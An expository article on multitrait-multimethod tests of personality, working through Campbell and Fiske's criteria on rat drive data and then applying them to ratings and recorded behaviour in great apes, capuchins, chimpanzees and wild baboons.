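# Multitrait-multimethod tests of personality in animals and language models

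## How the test works, shown on drives in rats

A multitrait-multimethod test checks whether a set of measurements separates the traits that a researcher wants to measure. The researcher measures several traits in the same group of subjects, using more than one method for each trait, and compares the correlations among all the scores. If boldness is a separate trait in dogs, for example, a dog that its handler rates as bold should also walk up quickly to a strange object, and those two scores should agree with each other better than either agrees with a score for sociability. Psychologists designed the test for people and have mostly used it on them, but researchers have since applied it, or a substantial part of it, to apes, baboons, dogs and language models.

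Researchers use the test to find out whether different methods pick out the same distinct traits. The scores may instead mostly reflect the method that produced them, or a single general dimension, perhaps little more than good versus bad, may underlie them all. How often methods converge on good versus bad is an open question, and the answer may well differ between a dog and a language model.

A trait here is a lasting way in which individuals, or models, differ in behaviour, such as boldness or caution. A method is a way of obtaining scores, such as ratings by observers, counts of coded behaviour, a standardized test, or a questionnaire that the subject answers about itself. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, gave the test its standard form. They treated every test as a "trait-method unit", whose scores depend on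 both the trait and the method. A classmate's rating of a child's honesty, for example, depends on how honest the child is and on how children rate each other. Method variance is the part of the differences in scores that comes from the method rather than the trait.

Two kinds of evidence follow from this. The first, convergent validity, is agreement between different methods that measure the same trait. It differs from reliability, which is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait in nearly the same way, such as giving one questionnaire twice. Campbell and Fiske placed reliability and validity on a continuum, with validity at the end where the methods differ most. In an unsent letter to the psychologist Lee Cronbach, Campbell wrote that something "knowable in only one manner has untestable validity" (quoted in Thompson, 2026, *William Wimsatt, Donald Campbell, and the Idea of Robustness*).

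Discriminant validity is evidence that measures of different traits are distinct, because they correlate less than measures of the same trait do. A test can fail by correlating too highly with measures of other traits. The classic case in Campbell and Fiske is a test of social intelligence from the 1930s. Three of its subtests correlated with each other at .23 to .31, but they correlated at .29 to .40 with subtests of mental alertness that used different kinds of task. The social intelligence subtests therefore measured social intelligence no better than they measured general mental ability.

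Ratings by people carry a form of method variance called the halo effect. Thorndike (1920), in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, looked back at a study of employees of two large industrial corporations, in which raters judged each man's intelligence, industry, technical skill, reliability and other qualities. The ratings of these qualities correlated very highly and very evenly with one another. Thorndike concluded that the raters thought of each man as rather good or rather inferior in general and let that feeling influence every judgement.

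Thorndike had only common sense to support his view that a correlation of .63 between teachers' intelligence and voice quality was unreasonable. Most people would agree with him, but two traits can also correlate because they really do occur together, and distinguishing this from halo takes a second method. Campbell and Fiske reprint data on 166 people whose peers had rated their intelligence and effort, and who also had objective scores for both. The two ratings correlated at .66 and the two objective scores at .10. Each rating agreed to some extent with its own objective score (.46 for intelligence, .40 for effort), but the objective score for effort correlated slightly better with rated intelligence (.46) than with rated effort.

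### Anderson's rats

Most of the data sets Campbell and Fiske collected came from people, but one came from E. E. Anderson's 1937 study of drives in male albino rats. Although a drive is more like a passing state than boldness is, rats may differ consistently in how strongly hunger or thirst motivates them, and these differences can serve as traits.

The excerpt covers hunger, thirst and sex drive, measured with an obstruction box and an activity wheel. An obstruction box puts a barrier, typically an electrified floor grid, between the rat and food, water or a mate, and the experimenter records how readily the rat crosses it. In *Animal Motivation*, Warden dates the Columbia University version to 1924 and describes a plan to use it to compare these three drives. The activity wheel is a revolving cage with a counter that records how much the rat runs. The two methods differ unusually widely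 in what the rat has to do.

The table gives all the correlations. Reliabilities are in brackets where the original study reported them, and correlations between the box and wheel measures of the same drive are in bold.

| | Box: hunger | Box: thirst | Box: sex | Wheel: hunger | Wheel: thirst | Wheel: sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box: hunger | (.58) | | | | | |
| Box: thirst | .54 | | | | | |
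| Box: sex | .46 | .70 | | | | |
| Wheel: hunger | **.48** | .31 | .37 | (.83) | | |
| Wheel: thirst | .35 | **.33** | .43 | .87 | (.92) | |
| Wheel: sex | .31 | .37 | .44 | .69 | .78 | |

A table like this, with every correlation among several traits each measured by several methods, is called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Campbell and Fiske proposed four criteria for interpreting one.

**Measures of the same trait must agree across methods.** Their correlations should differ significantly from zero and be large enough to justify further checking. The correlation is .48 for hunger, .33 for thirst and .44 for sex, but Campbell and Fiske refused to count the value for sex because of when the rats took the tests. They don't report the number of rats, so the table alone doesn't show whether these correlations are significant. A correlation of .33 needs about 36 rats to be significant at the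 usual 5% level.

**Same-trait agreement must exceed the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method.** In the rats, these baseline correlations run from .31 to .43. Hunger passes because its same-trait correlation of .48 exceeds all four values in its row and column (.31, .37, .35 and .31). Thirst fails because its same-trait correlation of .33 exceeds only one of its four comparison values. A rat's thirst score in the wheel predicted its sex drive in the box (.43) better than it predicted its thirst there. Campbell and Fiske remark that this requirement looks too obvious to need stating, but that published measures often fail it.

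They also use a weaker version elsewhere in the paper, which requires only that the two same-trait values combined exceed the two cross-trait values combined. Hunger and thirst pass this version, .81 to .66, though nearly all of the margin comes from hunger.

**Same-trait agreement should also exceed the correlations between different traits within one method.** The rat data mostly fail this test. Hunger's same-trait correlation of .48 is slightly higher than the correlation between hunger and sex drive in the box (.46), but lower than the one between hunger and thirst in the box (.54) and much lower than any in the wheel, where the three drives correlate at .69 to .87. Thirst fails every such comparison, and the sex scores would too. In the wheel, hunger and thirst correlate at .87, about as strongly as two measurements of the same drive would, given the scores' reliabilities of .83 and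 .92.

**The traits should show the same pattern of relationships wherever they appear.** Thirst and sex drive are the closest pair in the box (.70), so they should also be the closest pair in the wheel and across the two methods. They are the closest in both sets of cross-method values (.37 and .43), but in the wheel hunger and thirst are closer. The pattern is fairly consistent, but with three traits each set has only three correlations to rank, so a partial match will often occur by chance. Campbell and Fiske don't comment on the pattern in the rats.

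Campbell and Fiske did not count the value for sex drive. The box score was taken before the rats had an opportunity for sex, and the wheel score afterwards. That opportunity may have satisfied the drive or aroused it, so the two scores may describe the same animal in different conditions, and their agreement does not show that the two methods measured the same thing. If the value had been counted, sex drive would have exceeded its baseline by only .01 (.44 against .43).

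It is harder to explain why the baseline is so high. If hunger, thirst and sex drive were unrelated, and running in a wheel had nothing in common with crossing a barrier, thirst in one apparatus should not correlate with sex drive in the other. Campbell and Fiske give two possible explanations and don't choose between them. The drives may be correlated, so that a rat with a strong appetite for one thing has a strong appetite for others. Or the methods may overlap, because a vigorous, healthy rat does more of everything. They add that the two methods seemed about as independent as anyone was likely to achieve, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

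Tryon (1942), in *Individual Differences*, a survey of the work on animals, concluded instead from Anderson's studies as a whole that the drives were rather independent, because correlations between different apparatus were generally low. The excerpt does not support that inference, because correlations between apparatus are also low for the same drive. They average .42 over the three drives, compared with .36 for different drives. A low correlation between hunger in the box and thirst in the wheel is therefore little evidence of how hunger relates to thirst. Tryon considered many more measures than these six, and the wider set may support his conclusion better.

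His survey does help explain the wheel. Rats differ enormously in how much they run. In one group, the median day's distance was about 8 miles for some animals and 180 feet for others, and five days of running gave a reliability of .97. Another experimenter bred an active and an inactive strain in twelve generations. These differences are method variance to someone studying hunger but the trait itself to someone studying activity. Campbell and Fiske accept that the line between trait and method depends on what the test's author set out to measure. That line is not always clear. Stone and Barker, in *Spontaneous Activity, Direct and Indirect Measures of Sexual Drive*, note that castration sharply reduces a male rat's running in a revolving drum, so part of what looks like an effect of the apparatus may reflect sex drive.

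In the same paper, schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test provided a second score for each trait. Within the classmates' ratings, the four traits correlated with one another at .63 to .78, close to the reliabilities of those ratings (.74 to .89). Across the two methods, the same trait correlated at .13, .12, .10 and .16, hardly more than different traits did (.01 to .16). The ratings and test scores had almost nothing in common, even though these were the four best traits out of eight. The rats' box and wheel scores had more in common, though most of it was not specific to any drive.

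### One number, two explanations

Writing a score as a sum shows what each region of the matrix can establish. Take a subject's score on trait $j$ by method $k$ and split it into four parts:

$$X_{jk} = \sqrt{g}\,G + \sqrt{t}\,T_j + \sqrt{m}\,M_k + \sqrt{e}\,E_{jk}$$

$G$ is a general part that enters every score. $T_j$ belongs to one trait and enters that trait's scores under every method, $M_k$ belongs to one method and enters that method's scores for every trait, and $E_{jk}$ is chance error. We assume that each part has a variance of one and that the parts are uncorrelated. Then $g$, $t$, $m$ and $e$ are the shares of the variance that the four parts contribute, and they add up to one.

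Under these assumptions, the correlation between two scores is the total share of their common parts. Two scores for the same trait by different methods have $G$ and $T_j$ in common, so they correlate at $g + t$. Two scores for different traits by the same method have $G$ and $M_k$ in common, so they correlate at $g + m$. Scores that differ in both trait and method have only $G$ in common, so they correlate at $g$. Two scores from repeating the same measurement have everything except error in common, so reliability is $g + t + m$.

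In each of two imaginary studies, the two methods' measurements of the same trait correlate at .40, and the method's own share is .30.

| | Mostly general | Mostly specific |
|---|---|---|
| General share, g | .30 | .05 |
| Trait share, t | .10 | .35 |
| Same trait, different methods (g + t) | .40 | .40 |
| Different traits, different methods (g) | .30 | .05 |
| Different traits, same method (g + m) | .60 | .35 |
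| Reliability (g + t + m) | .70 | .70 |

The two studies have the same convergence and reliability, and the difference between them shows only when a second trait is measured. The baseline is then .30 in the first study and .05 in the second. This means that three quarters of the agreement in the first study has nothing to do with the particular trait, compared with one eighth in the second. Same-trait agreement exceeds the correlations within a method only in the second study.

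Combining methods does not fix this. If each researcher averages the two methods to get a better score for each trait, the averaged scores for two different traits correlate at .64 in the mostly general study and .29 in the mostly specific one. As the number of methods grows, these correlations approach $g/(g+t)$, which is .75 in the first study and .125 in the second. Averaging over many methods removes the effects of each method and the random error, but not the general part.

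For the rats, the averages give a $g$ of about .36, a $t$ of about .06, and method shares of roughly .21 for the box and .42 for the wheel. These figures are crude because the model gives every drive the same shares, and the drives clearly differ. Taken separately, hunger is about .15 above the average of its own baseline, while thirst is slightly below its baseline. A share of variance cannot be negative, so in practice the thirst result means that the data show no sign of a separate thirst drive.

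The matrix does not explain the general part. Campbell and Fiske illustrate this with a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that came in a verbal and a pictorial version. The psychologist P. E. Vernon had estimated that a general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variance, the version of the test for about 21½% and the subject matter for about 11½%. A general factor is one dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among measures of supposedly different traits. The simple model gives almost the same figures, with a $g$ of .47, an $m$ of .165 and a $t$ of .09, each divided by the average reliability of .77. The 61% could reflect real competence, from workshop experience or general ability. It could equally reflect the multiple-choice format and answer sheets that both versions used, or differences in how hard people tried. Campbell and Fiske called the factor "uninterpretable"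 without methods and traits that differed more.

Later researchers mostly replaced comparison by eye with confirmatory factor models, in which the analyst specifies the factors in advance and a program estimates how strongly each measure depends on them. Maul (2013), in *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement*, writes a common version as $y = \tau + \Lambda_T T + \Lambda_M M + e$, where $y$ is a person's set of scores, $\tau$ a set of constants, $T$ and $M$ the person's standing on the trait and method factors, the two $\Lambda$ matrices the strength of each dependence, and $e$ what is left over. He points out that nothing in the mathematics makes one set of factors traits and the other methods, since both vary from person to person and differ only in which measures depend on them. If the model lets traits correlate with each other and methods correlate with each other, either set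 of correlations could account for a high correlation between different traits measured by different methods, the same ambiguity as in the rat data. Such models often reach no solution or an impossible one, such as a negative variance. Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart (2015), in *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models*, studied cases in which one method factor shrinks to nothing, so that the supposed trait factor represents the trait as that one method measures it. In their simulations, this happened more often when the methods were different in kind, like self-reports and parents' reports, and the model gave every method its own factor with freely estimated loadings. The usual fit indices frequently did not show that the model was wrong.

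### When a general factor is evaluative

A factor can be general for many reasons, so finding a general factor does not show that it is evaluative. Psychologists also disagree over whether human personality has a general factor at all. In rats, running more in the wheel and crossing more barriers in the box are not signs of a better animal. Counting wheel turns does not involve a judge's opinion, so it is hard to see how halo could produce the shared .36 in Anderson's data.

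A general evaluative factor is a general factor on which measures load according to how desirable people judge each trait to be. A measure's loading is, roughly, its correlation with the factor. Testing whether a general factor is evaluative therefore requires separate ratings of how desirable each trait is, preferably from people who have not rated the subjects. It supports the evaluative interpretation if desirable traits load at one end, undesirable traits at the other and neutral traits near zero. If the loadings do not follow desirability, the general factor reflects something other than evaluation.

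This depends heavily on the choice of traits. Courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive are all desirable in a schoolchild, so positive correlations among them fit an evaluative factor but also many other explanations. Pairs of words that describe similar conduct but differ in approval are more useful, such as "bold" and "reckless" or "cautious" and "timid", where the first word in each pair is the approving one. If the factor is evaluative, bold and cautious should load together against reckless and timid. If it is about risk-taking, bold and reckless should load together against cautious and timid.

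The effect of evaluation also depends on which methods' scores it enters. Halo in a single group of raters raises the correlations within that method, so in the simple model it is part of $M$ and does not distort the baseline. It becomes part of $G$ when the other method has a similar bias. Self-reports are prone to social desirability bias, a tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. If a subject flatters itself on every trait and its raters like it, ratings and self-reports will agree about different traits nearly as well as about the same one. Campbell and Fiske saw this bias in self-reports in a study of 124 trainee clinical psychologists, whose ratings of themselves bunched toward the favourable end. Questionnaires can also show what looks like a general factor without any evaluation, because of a directional response bias, a tendency to answer toward one end of the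 scale whatever the item says. For these reasons, an evaluative factor is harder to dismiss when it appears in both observers' ratings and coded behaviour than when it appears in two kinds of opinion, such as ratings and self-reports.

### Unreliable scores and small samples

Random error lowers every correlation, but by different amounts. According to Tryon (1931), a measure's correlation with any other measure cannot exceed the square root of its own reliability. The hunger score from the box has a reliability of .58, so its correlation with any other measure cannot exceed .76, however good that measure is.

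The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities to estimate the correlation between error-free scores. It raises the correlation between hunger in the box and hunger in the wheel from .48 to about .69, and the correlation between hunger in the box and thirst in the wheel from .35 to .48. The difference between these correlations grows from .13 to .21, which somewhat strengthens the case for a separate hunger drive. Within the wheel, the correlation between hunger and thirst rises from .87 to almost exactly 1, which leaves no evidence that the wheel distinguishes the two. Correlations involving thirst in the box cannot be corrected because the table includes no reliability for it.

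Unequal reliabilities can also make one method look more dominant than it is. The schoolchildren's word-association scores had reliabilities of only .28 to .42, and a test that unreliable would have correlated weakly with the classmates' ratings even if both had measured honesty. Correcting for this unreliability raises the same-trait correlations between the two methods from .10–.16 to .18–.28, which is still far below the correlations among the ratings. Corrected values call for some caution because dividing by a small number also magnifies chance errors.

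The choice of subjects has a similar effect. If the animals are all much alike on a trait, the correlations between methods shrink because there is little variation to measure. Tryon warned that an inbred stock of laboratory rats may show hardly any individual differences. Campbell and Fiske thought the worst case was a sample that varies normally on some traits and very little on others, because traits then pass or fail for reasons unrelated to the measures.

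The last limit is sample size. The test needs many subjects because it depends on differences between correlations. A correlation of .40 in 30 subjects has a 95% confidence interval from about .05 to .66. With 124 subjects, as in the study of trainee psychologists, the interval still runs from .24 to .54. That study covered 22 traits, so each same-trait correlation had to be higher than 42 others in every pairing of methods, and some were bound to fail by chance. Assertiveness, one of the best traits in the set, correlated at .46 between trainees' own ratings and those of their teammates, but self-rated assertiveness correlated at .48 with teammates' ratings of talkativeness. Campbell and Fiske kept the trait. They counted how many of the 42 comparisons each trait failed, and by that looser standard 13 of the 22 traits held up in all three pairings of self, teammates and staff.

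The two imaginary studies need very different numbers of subjects. In the mostly specific study, same-trait agreement exceeds the baseline by .35. By the usual large-sample formula for comparing two correlations that share a measure, that gap reaches significance at the 5% level with about 35 subjects. In the mostly general study the gap is only .10, and about 260 subjects are needed. With a small sample, researchers can therefore detect a sharply distinct trait, but when a general factor dominates, they usually can't tell a weak trait from none.

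## Great apes assessed by behaviour measures and two kinds of rating

Anderson studied rats without using raters, but ape researchers often rely on ratings from people who know the animals, so they have to separate the ape's traits from the rater's impression of it. In *Personality assessment in the Great Apes*, Uher and Asendorpf (2008) compared three methods in 20 apes at Leipzig Zoo: recorded behaviour, keepers' ratings of specific behaviours, and keepers' ratings on adjectives such as "curious". They knew of no earlier multitrait-multimethod test in a non-human primate. Their design was suitable for one, but they published only a small part of the matrix.

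### How they chose and measured the traits

Researchers who study human personality often start from everyday trait words, assuming that people have coined words for the differences that matter to them. Uher and Asendorpf saw no reason to expect that people have done this for apes. Borrowed word lists also limit what a study can find. In chimpanzees, one adjective list had produced three personality dimensions and another, based on a human questionnaire, six.

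Uher started from behaviour instead. She reviewed the biological literature on bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans, listed the behaviours common to each species and the situations in which they typically occur, and crossed the two lists. For instance, an ape that meets an unfamiliar object may spot it quickly (vigilance), investigate it (curiosity), play with it (playfulness), scratch itself (arousability), scream or flee (anxiousness), or attack it (aggressiveness). This gave the same 19 traits for all four species. Some, such as food orientation and sexual activity, rarely appear in models of human personality. The traits are distinct by definition, but only data can show whether an ape's curiosity varies separately from its playfulness.

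In *Personality in the behaviour of great apes*, Uher, Asendorpf and Call (2008) recorded 76 behaviours in 14 laboratory tests and two kinds of group observation. Only 16 of the apes, four from each species, took the laboratory tests. In one test, the experimenter wore a rubber mask, a wig and a parka and offered the ape 20 grapes. The longer the ape took to accept the first grape, the higher its anxiousness score. In another, an ape that had learned to press buttons for food was given a box of 20 buttons that delivered nothing, and the time it spent pressing them counted toward its persistence score. The researchers repeated most tests two or three times within about 15 days, then ran the whole programme again after a break of about two weeks. An ape's score for each trait was the average of its standardized scores on all the relevant behaviours.

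Ten keepers rated the apes, four or five to each ape, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The 34 behaviour items used verbs and usually named a situation. For curiosity, one behaviour item was that the ape "often touches new objects (e.g. enrichment items) at great length", and the adjective item was that the ape "is very curious". A keeper rating a behaviour item judges how often the ape does a particular thing, whereas a keeper rating an adjective item has to decide what counts as curious and sum up the ape's behaviour. Competitiveness and self-care had no rating items, which left 17 traits with scores from all three methods.

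The keepers and the observers did not know each other's scores, although a few keepers helped with two of the tests. The two sets of ratings were much less independent of each other, because the same keepers gave both in one session, with the 51 items mixed together on a screen.

### Reliability and stability

Two observers who coded the same sessions agreed closely, with an average reliability of .96. The keepers' combined ratings had average reliabilities of .81 for behaviour items and .83 for adjectives, but for a single keeper these would have been only .37 and .44. A few items had poor agreement in one of the two rounds, but Uher and Asendorpf kept them.

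Over about five weeks, both kinds of rating were very stable, with an average correlation of .88 between rounds. The average for the behaviour measures was .77, and their correlations varied much more from trait to trait. The ratings may be more stable because keepers average out an ape's good and bad days, or because they form a view of the animal and repeat it. Uher and Asendorpf advise caution about claims of stability that rest on ratings alone.

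The apes behaved consistently within a situation but much less so across situations. For the eight traits that Uher and colleagues could compare across situations, scores from different situations correlated at only .19 on average. The average correlation among four tests of aggressiveness was .25, and persistence with the button box correlated at −.30 with persistence at the enrichment boxes in the enclosure. By the standard formula, a score averaged over three situations that correlate at .19 would correlate at only about .41 with a score from three new ones. An ape's trait score in this study therefore depends partly on which tests the researchers chose.

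### Agreement trait by trait

The table gives the stability of each behaviour measure and the same-trait correlation for each pair of methods. Correlations between methods are in bold if they are significant at the 5% level.

| Trait | Stability of behaviour measure | Behaviour measure and behaviour rating | Behaviour measure and adjective | Behaviour rating and adjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | .78 | **.48** | **.47** | **.97** |
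| Physical activity | .76 | **.63** | **.58** | **.95** |
| Gregariousness | .85 | .44 | .34 | **.94** |
| Sexual activity | .25 | **.62** | **.48** | **.90** |
| Dominance | .76 | **.73** | **.61** | **.88** |
| Friendliness to youngsters | .97 | **.76** | **.67** | **.88** |
| Food orientation | .83 | **.69** | **.54** | **.87** |
| Aggressiveness to humans | .85 | **.76** | .30 | **.71** |
| Vigilance | .89 | .33 | −.15 | **.69** |
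| Curiosity | .70 | **.72** | **.55** | **.68** |
| Distractibility | .74 | .41 | .40 | **.68** |
| Playfulness | .91 | **.57** | .43 | **.63** |
| Impulsiveness | .29 | **.51** | .33 | .42 |
| Friendliness to humans | .78 | **.56** | .00 | .29 |
| Anxiousness | .87 | **.69** | .12 | .21 |
| Arousability | .59 | .28 | .18 | .11 |
| Friendliness to conspecifics | .76 | **.63** | −.06 | .00 |

Uher and Asendorpf report average correlations of .56 between behaviour measures and behaviour ratings, .35 between behaviour measures and adjective ratings, and .71 between the two kinds of rating. Unreliable adjectives can't explain the gap between .56 and .35, since the two kinds of item were about equally reliable. Part of the gap arises because Uher and Asendorpf wrote the behaviour items to match behaviours they measured in the tests and observations, while the adjectives named no situation. For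 example, the behaviour items for arousability described excitement before feeding. They correlated at .60 with recorded excitement before feeding and at −.22 with excitement in strange situations, while the adjective "excitable" correlated at .07 and .42 respectively. The keepers seem not to have understood "excitable" as the researchers intended.

With so few apes, the order of the traits within a column of the table is not very reliable. If every trait had the same true correlation between recorded behaviour and behaviour ratings, chance alone would produce about as much spread as the table shows. The same is true of recorded behaviour and adjectives. The table is therefore poor evidence that dominance is easier to measure than gregariousness. The behaviour measure for sexual activity had a reliability of only .40 over both rounds, so its correlation with any other measure should not exceed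 about .63. Its correlation with the behaviour ratings was .62, which is suspiciously close to that limit. The correlations between the two kinds of rating, however, vary more than twice as much as chance would explain, so keepers used some adjectives in line with the behaviour items and others not.

The published figures are enough to test only the first of Campbell and Fiske's four criteria, that measures of the same trait agree across methods. Behaviour measures agreed with behaviour ratings for 13 of the 17 traits and with adjective ratings for seven. The two kinds of rating agreed with each other for 12 traits, but this is weaker evidence because the same people supplied both. For persistence, physical activity and gregariousness, the two ratings correlated at .94 or above, about as well as one rating method would correlate with itself.

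The other three criteria require correlations between different traits, which Uher and Asendorpf did not publish and the companion paper's results don't include. Measuring 17 traits with three methods gives 51 scores and 1,275 correlations between them. Uher and Asendorpf report the 51 correlations that link the same trait across methods. Of the rest, 816 link different traits across methods and would supply the baseline, and 408 link different traits within a method.

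Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the agreement is specific to each trait. In Anderson's rats the baseline averaged .36. If it were as high in the apes, none of the average agreement of .35 between recorded behaviour and adjectives would be specific to each trait, but a good deal of the .56 for behaviour ratings still would be. The apes' baseline might well be lower than the rats'.

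### Do adjectives carry a general impression?

Uher and Asendorpf suspected that a keeper's liking for an ape creates a stronger halo effect in adjective ratings than in ratings of behaviour items. To test how adjective ratings relate to behaviour, they used mediation analysis, a way to check whether a link between two measures disappears after controlling for a third.

For example, apes that behaved more dominantly also scored higher on the dominance adjective (.61). When Uher and Asendorpf predicted the adjective rating from recorded behaviour and the behaviour rating together, the behaviour rating had a weight of .97 and recorded behaviour a weight of −.10. Once they knew how a keeper had rated an ape's specific dominant behaviours, recorded behaviour did not help them predict the adjective rating. If recorded behaviour is related to the adjective only through the behaviour rating, the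 correlation between them should be the product of their correlations with the behaviour rating. That product is .73 × .88, or .64, close to the .61 they found.

Mediation analysis requires recorded behaviour to correlate with both kinds of rating, and only seven of the 17 traits met this condition at the 5% level. Six of the seven showed full mediation, with curiosity the exception, and playfulness also showed it under a looser threshold. Uher and Asendorpf nevertheless describe mediation as the result for most traits.

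Uher and Asendorpf infer that keepers rate apes on adjectives by recalling specific behaviours. That is plausible, but correlations from a single session can't establish the order of the steps. A keeper might equally start from the view that an ape is dominant and base both kinds of rating on it. The behaviour items would still account for the correlation between the adjective ratings and recorded behaviour, since they describe the same acts as the tests.

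The mediation result also leaves open whether a general impression affects the ratings, because the analysis takes one trait at a time. A correlation of .35 means that recorded behaviour shares only about 12% of the variance in adjective ratings. The rest of the variance in the ratings could reflect a general impression, error, or accurate knowledge of how the ape behaves in situations the researchers never tested. Uher and Asendorpf take this last possibility seriously.

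The two ratings of an ape's friendliness to other apes correlated at .00, which makes a strong halo across both kinds of rating somewhat less likely. If raters' liking for an ape had raised all its ratings, it should have raised both of these, because friendliness is a very flattering trait. With 20 apes, however, the true correlation could be as high as .44. The behaviour ratings, which concerned grooming and sitting in contact, correlated at .63 with recorded behaviour, while the adjective rating agreed with neither. Liking could still have affected the adjective ratings alone, since it is less likely to sway judgements of how much an ape grooms. Testing this would require the correlations between "friendly" and the other flattering adjectives, which Uher and Asendorpf did not publish.

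### Twenty apes from four species

Twenty apes are enough to show that keepers' ratings generally relate to behaviour that other people recorded. If the methods didn't agree on any trait, about one of the 17 correlations between behaviour measures and behaviour ratings would be significant by chance, but 13 were. The evidence for any single trait is much weaker. A correlation of .56 in 20 animals has a 95% confidence interval from .16 to .80, and one of .35 has an interval from −.11 to .69. When Uher and Asendorpf tested whether one pair of methods agreed better than another, they treated the 17 traits as the sample. Their tests therefore show that the difference holds across traits in these apes, but it might not hold in another 20 apes.

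Mixing species could also inflate the agreement between ratings and behaviour. If bonobos at Leipzig were more playful than gorillas, and keepers knew this, ratings and behaviour would agree across the whole group even if keepers could not tell which bonobos were more playful than others. Uher and colleagues found broadly similar average profiles in the four species, but five animals per species were too few to test for differences. No keeper rated all four species, so differences in how keepers used the rating scales could also appear as differences between species. None of the adjective items was reverse-keyed, so a gorilla keeper who tended to agree with statements would have raised the gorillas' scores on all 17 adjectives. This would look like a general factor in the adjective ratings. Reversing ten of the 34 behaviour items gave those ratings some protection against this.

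The sample was also too small for a factor analysis, as Uher and Asendorpf acknowledge. Their study therefore can't show whether the measures reflect 17 distinct traits, five, or only one.

### Whether ratings describe the ape or the rater

In 2008, Uher and Asendorpf argued that ratings do more than reflect the rater's own theory of personality. Uher later became much more critical of ratings. In *From observations of individual behaviour to social representations of personality*, Uher, Werner and Gosselt (2013) studied 104 crab-eating macaques over three years and treated ratings as evidence of how people represent animals. A social representation here is a set of ideas that a rater shares with a community, such as ideas about what males are like.

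Uher and Visalberghi (2016), in *Observations versus assessments of personality*, set out the full objection to ratings. An observer records an act when it happens, using a definition fixed in advance. A rater must recall an unknown selection of acts, compare the animal with an unknown set of others, and decide what "often" means. High agreement between raters doesn't solve this problem, because raters who share a stereotype will also agree.

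A study of capuchin monkeys used the same three methods. In the 15 to 26 animals with both kinds of data, the two kinds of rating correlated at .73 on average, but each correlated with recorded behaviour at just under .40. Behaviour ratings had no advantage over adjective ratings, which casts doubt on the ape study's most practical conclusion. Raters also reported sex differences in 12 of 20 traits, whereas recorded behaviour differed in only two, aggressiveness toward other capuchins and dominance. They rated males as much less anxious than females, while recorded behaviour suggested that males were slightly more anxious. When six raters explained what the items meant to them, only 54% to 60% of their descriptions matched the trait the researchers had in mind. For example, their interpretations of an item about a monkey that is quickly on the spot when there is food included "gluttonous",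 "reactive" and "dominant".

Researchers who defend ratings answer that social representations alone could not predict an animal's behaviour in a test the rater did not watch. The Leipzig keepers also agreed more about traits that were easier to see at the zoo (correlations of .67 for behaviour items and .63 for adjectives), as one would expect if they were drawing on observation. In a review cited by Uher and Asendorpf, the psychologist Samuel Gosling found that raters agree about animals roughly as well as they agree about people. Chotard, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for personality consistency across naturally occurring behavioral contexts in sanctuary chimpanzees*, add that ratings are quick to collect from large samples and that different methods may capture different sides of a trait. A rating that disagrees with a test may therefore describe something real that the test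 missed.

The defenders of ratings have the stronger case against the claim that ratings are only social representations. A milder version of Uher's objection is still plausible, that ratings contain both knowledge of the animal and stereotypes about it. The capuchin figures give this version some support, but the comparison included only 11 males and 16 females, so it could easily have missed modest differences in behaviour between the sexes. The behaviour measures were also less stable than the ratings.

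Shared stereotypes would enter both kinds of rating and raise the baseline, but they don't have to be evaluative. The capuchin raters saw males as more curious and persistent but also more impulsive and competitive, so they didn't simply think better or worse of males. Across 150 capuchins, the ratings formed five factors, no two of which shared more than about 14% of their variance, so the ratings reflected more than a single general impression.

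### Coded behaviour in sanctuary chimpanzees

Coded behaviour avoids much of this dispute because observers don't have to judge an animal's overall character. If apes differed mainly along one general dimension, that dimension should appear in behavioural data too. Chotard and colleagues filmed 22 chimpanzees at the Chimfunshi sanctuary in Zambia in 2013 and 2017, without setting up tests. They coded 22 behaviours that earlier research had linked to sociability, boldness, explorativeness or anxiety. They also noted whether each behaviour occurred during feeding, affiliation, resting or solitude, according to what most of the nearby chimpanzees were doing.

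Chotard and colleagues found that 64% of the behaviours that occurred in more than one context were reasonably consistent across at least two. Half of the 18 behaviours they could compare over the four years were consistent over that time. They ran a factor analysis on ten of the consistent behaviours and found three factors that together explained 58.6% of the variance. When they allowed the factors to correlate, the correlations were between −.06 and .05.

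This is some evidence against a single general dimension in chimpanzee behaviour, but it doesn't support the four planned traits very well. Only explorativeness formed its own factor, which consisted of two closely related behaviours, looking at something while touching it and looking at it while handling it. Chasing, playful contact and body contact formed a factor that mixed boldness and sociability. Vigilance, scratching, yawning and grooming formed one that mixed anxiety and sociability, though grooming loaded on it in 2013 and on no factor in 2017.

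Chotard and colleagues warn that the data set is small, with about two and a half hours of film per animal, and by a standard check the data were barely suitable for factor analysis. A general factor is also less likely to appear in a study like this, because the more time a chimpanzee spends grooming, the less it has for play. Since all the scores came from one method, the analysis can't separate traits from effects of the coding scheme. Scores on the anxiety and sociability factor were also much higher in one of the two enclosures, so that factor may partly reflect the group a chimpanzee lives in.

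## Boldness in wild baboons: observer ratings and field experiments

Research on wild baboons in Namibia began with one trait measured by two methods, whereas Chotard and colleagues measured several traits in chimpanzees by a single method. In *Evaluating animal personalities*, Carter, Marshall and colleagues (2011) compared observers' ratings of the baboons' boldness with a field experiment. They knew of no earlier comparison of these two methods in wild animals.

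### Ratings and an unfamiliar food

The study covered 58 chacma baboons, adults and juveniles, from two troops at Tsaobis Leopard Park. Seven observers who had followed the troops for three to six months scored the animals on a single item, from −2 for a shy baboon that "retreats readily from others or outside disturbances" and may be over-vigilant or fearful, to 2 for one that behaves in a positive, assured and bold manner. At least four observers rated each baboon, without discussing their scores, and Carter and colleagues took the median. The combined ratings had a reliability of .80. By the standard formula, this implies a reliability of about .40 for a single observer, similar to that of a single keeper at Leipzig Zoo.

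For the experiment, the researchers waited until a baboon was moving between food patches with no other baboon within 25 metres, then presented it with a hard-boiled egg or an egg-shaped bread roll, often dyed red or green. From film of each trial, they measured how long the baboon took to approach the food, to start handling it and to start eating it, and how long it spent inspecting it and handling it. A baboon that never approached got the maximum of 150 seconds. None of the raters saw these trials.

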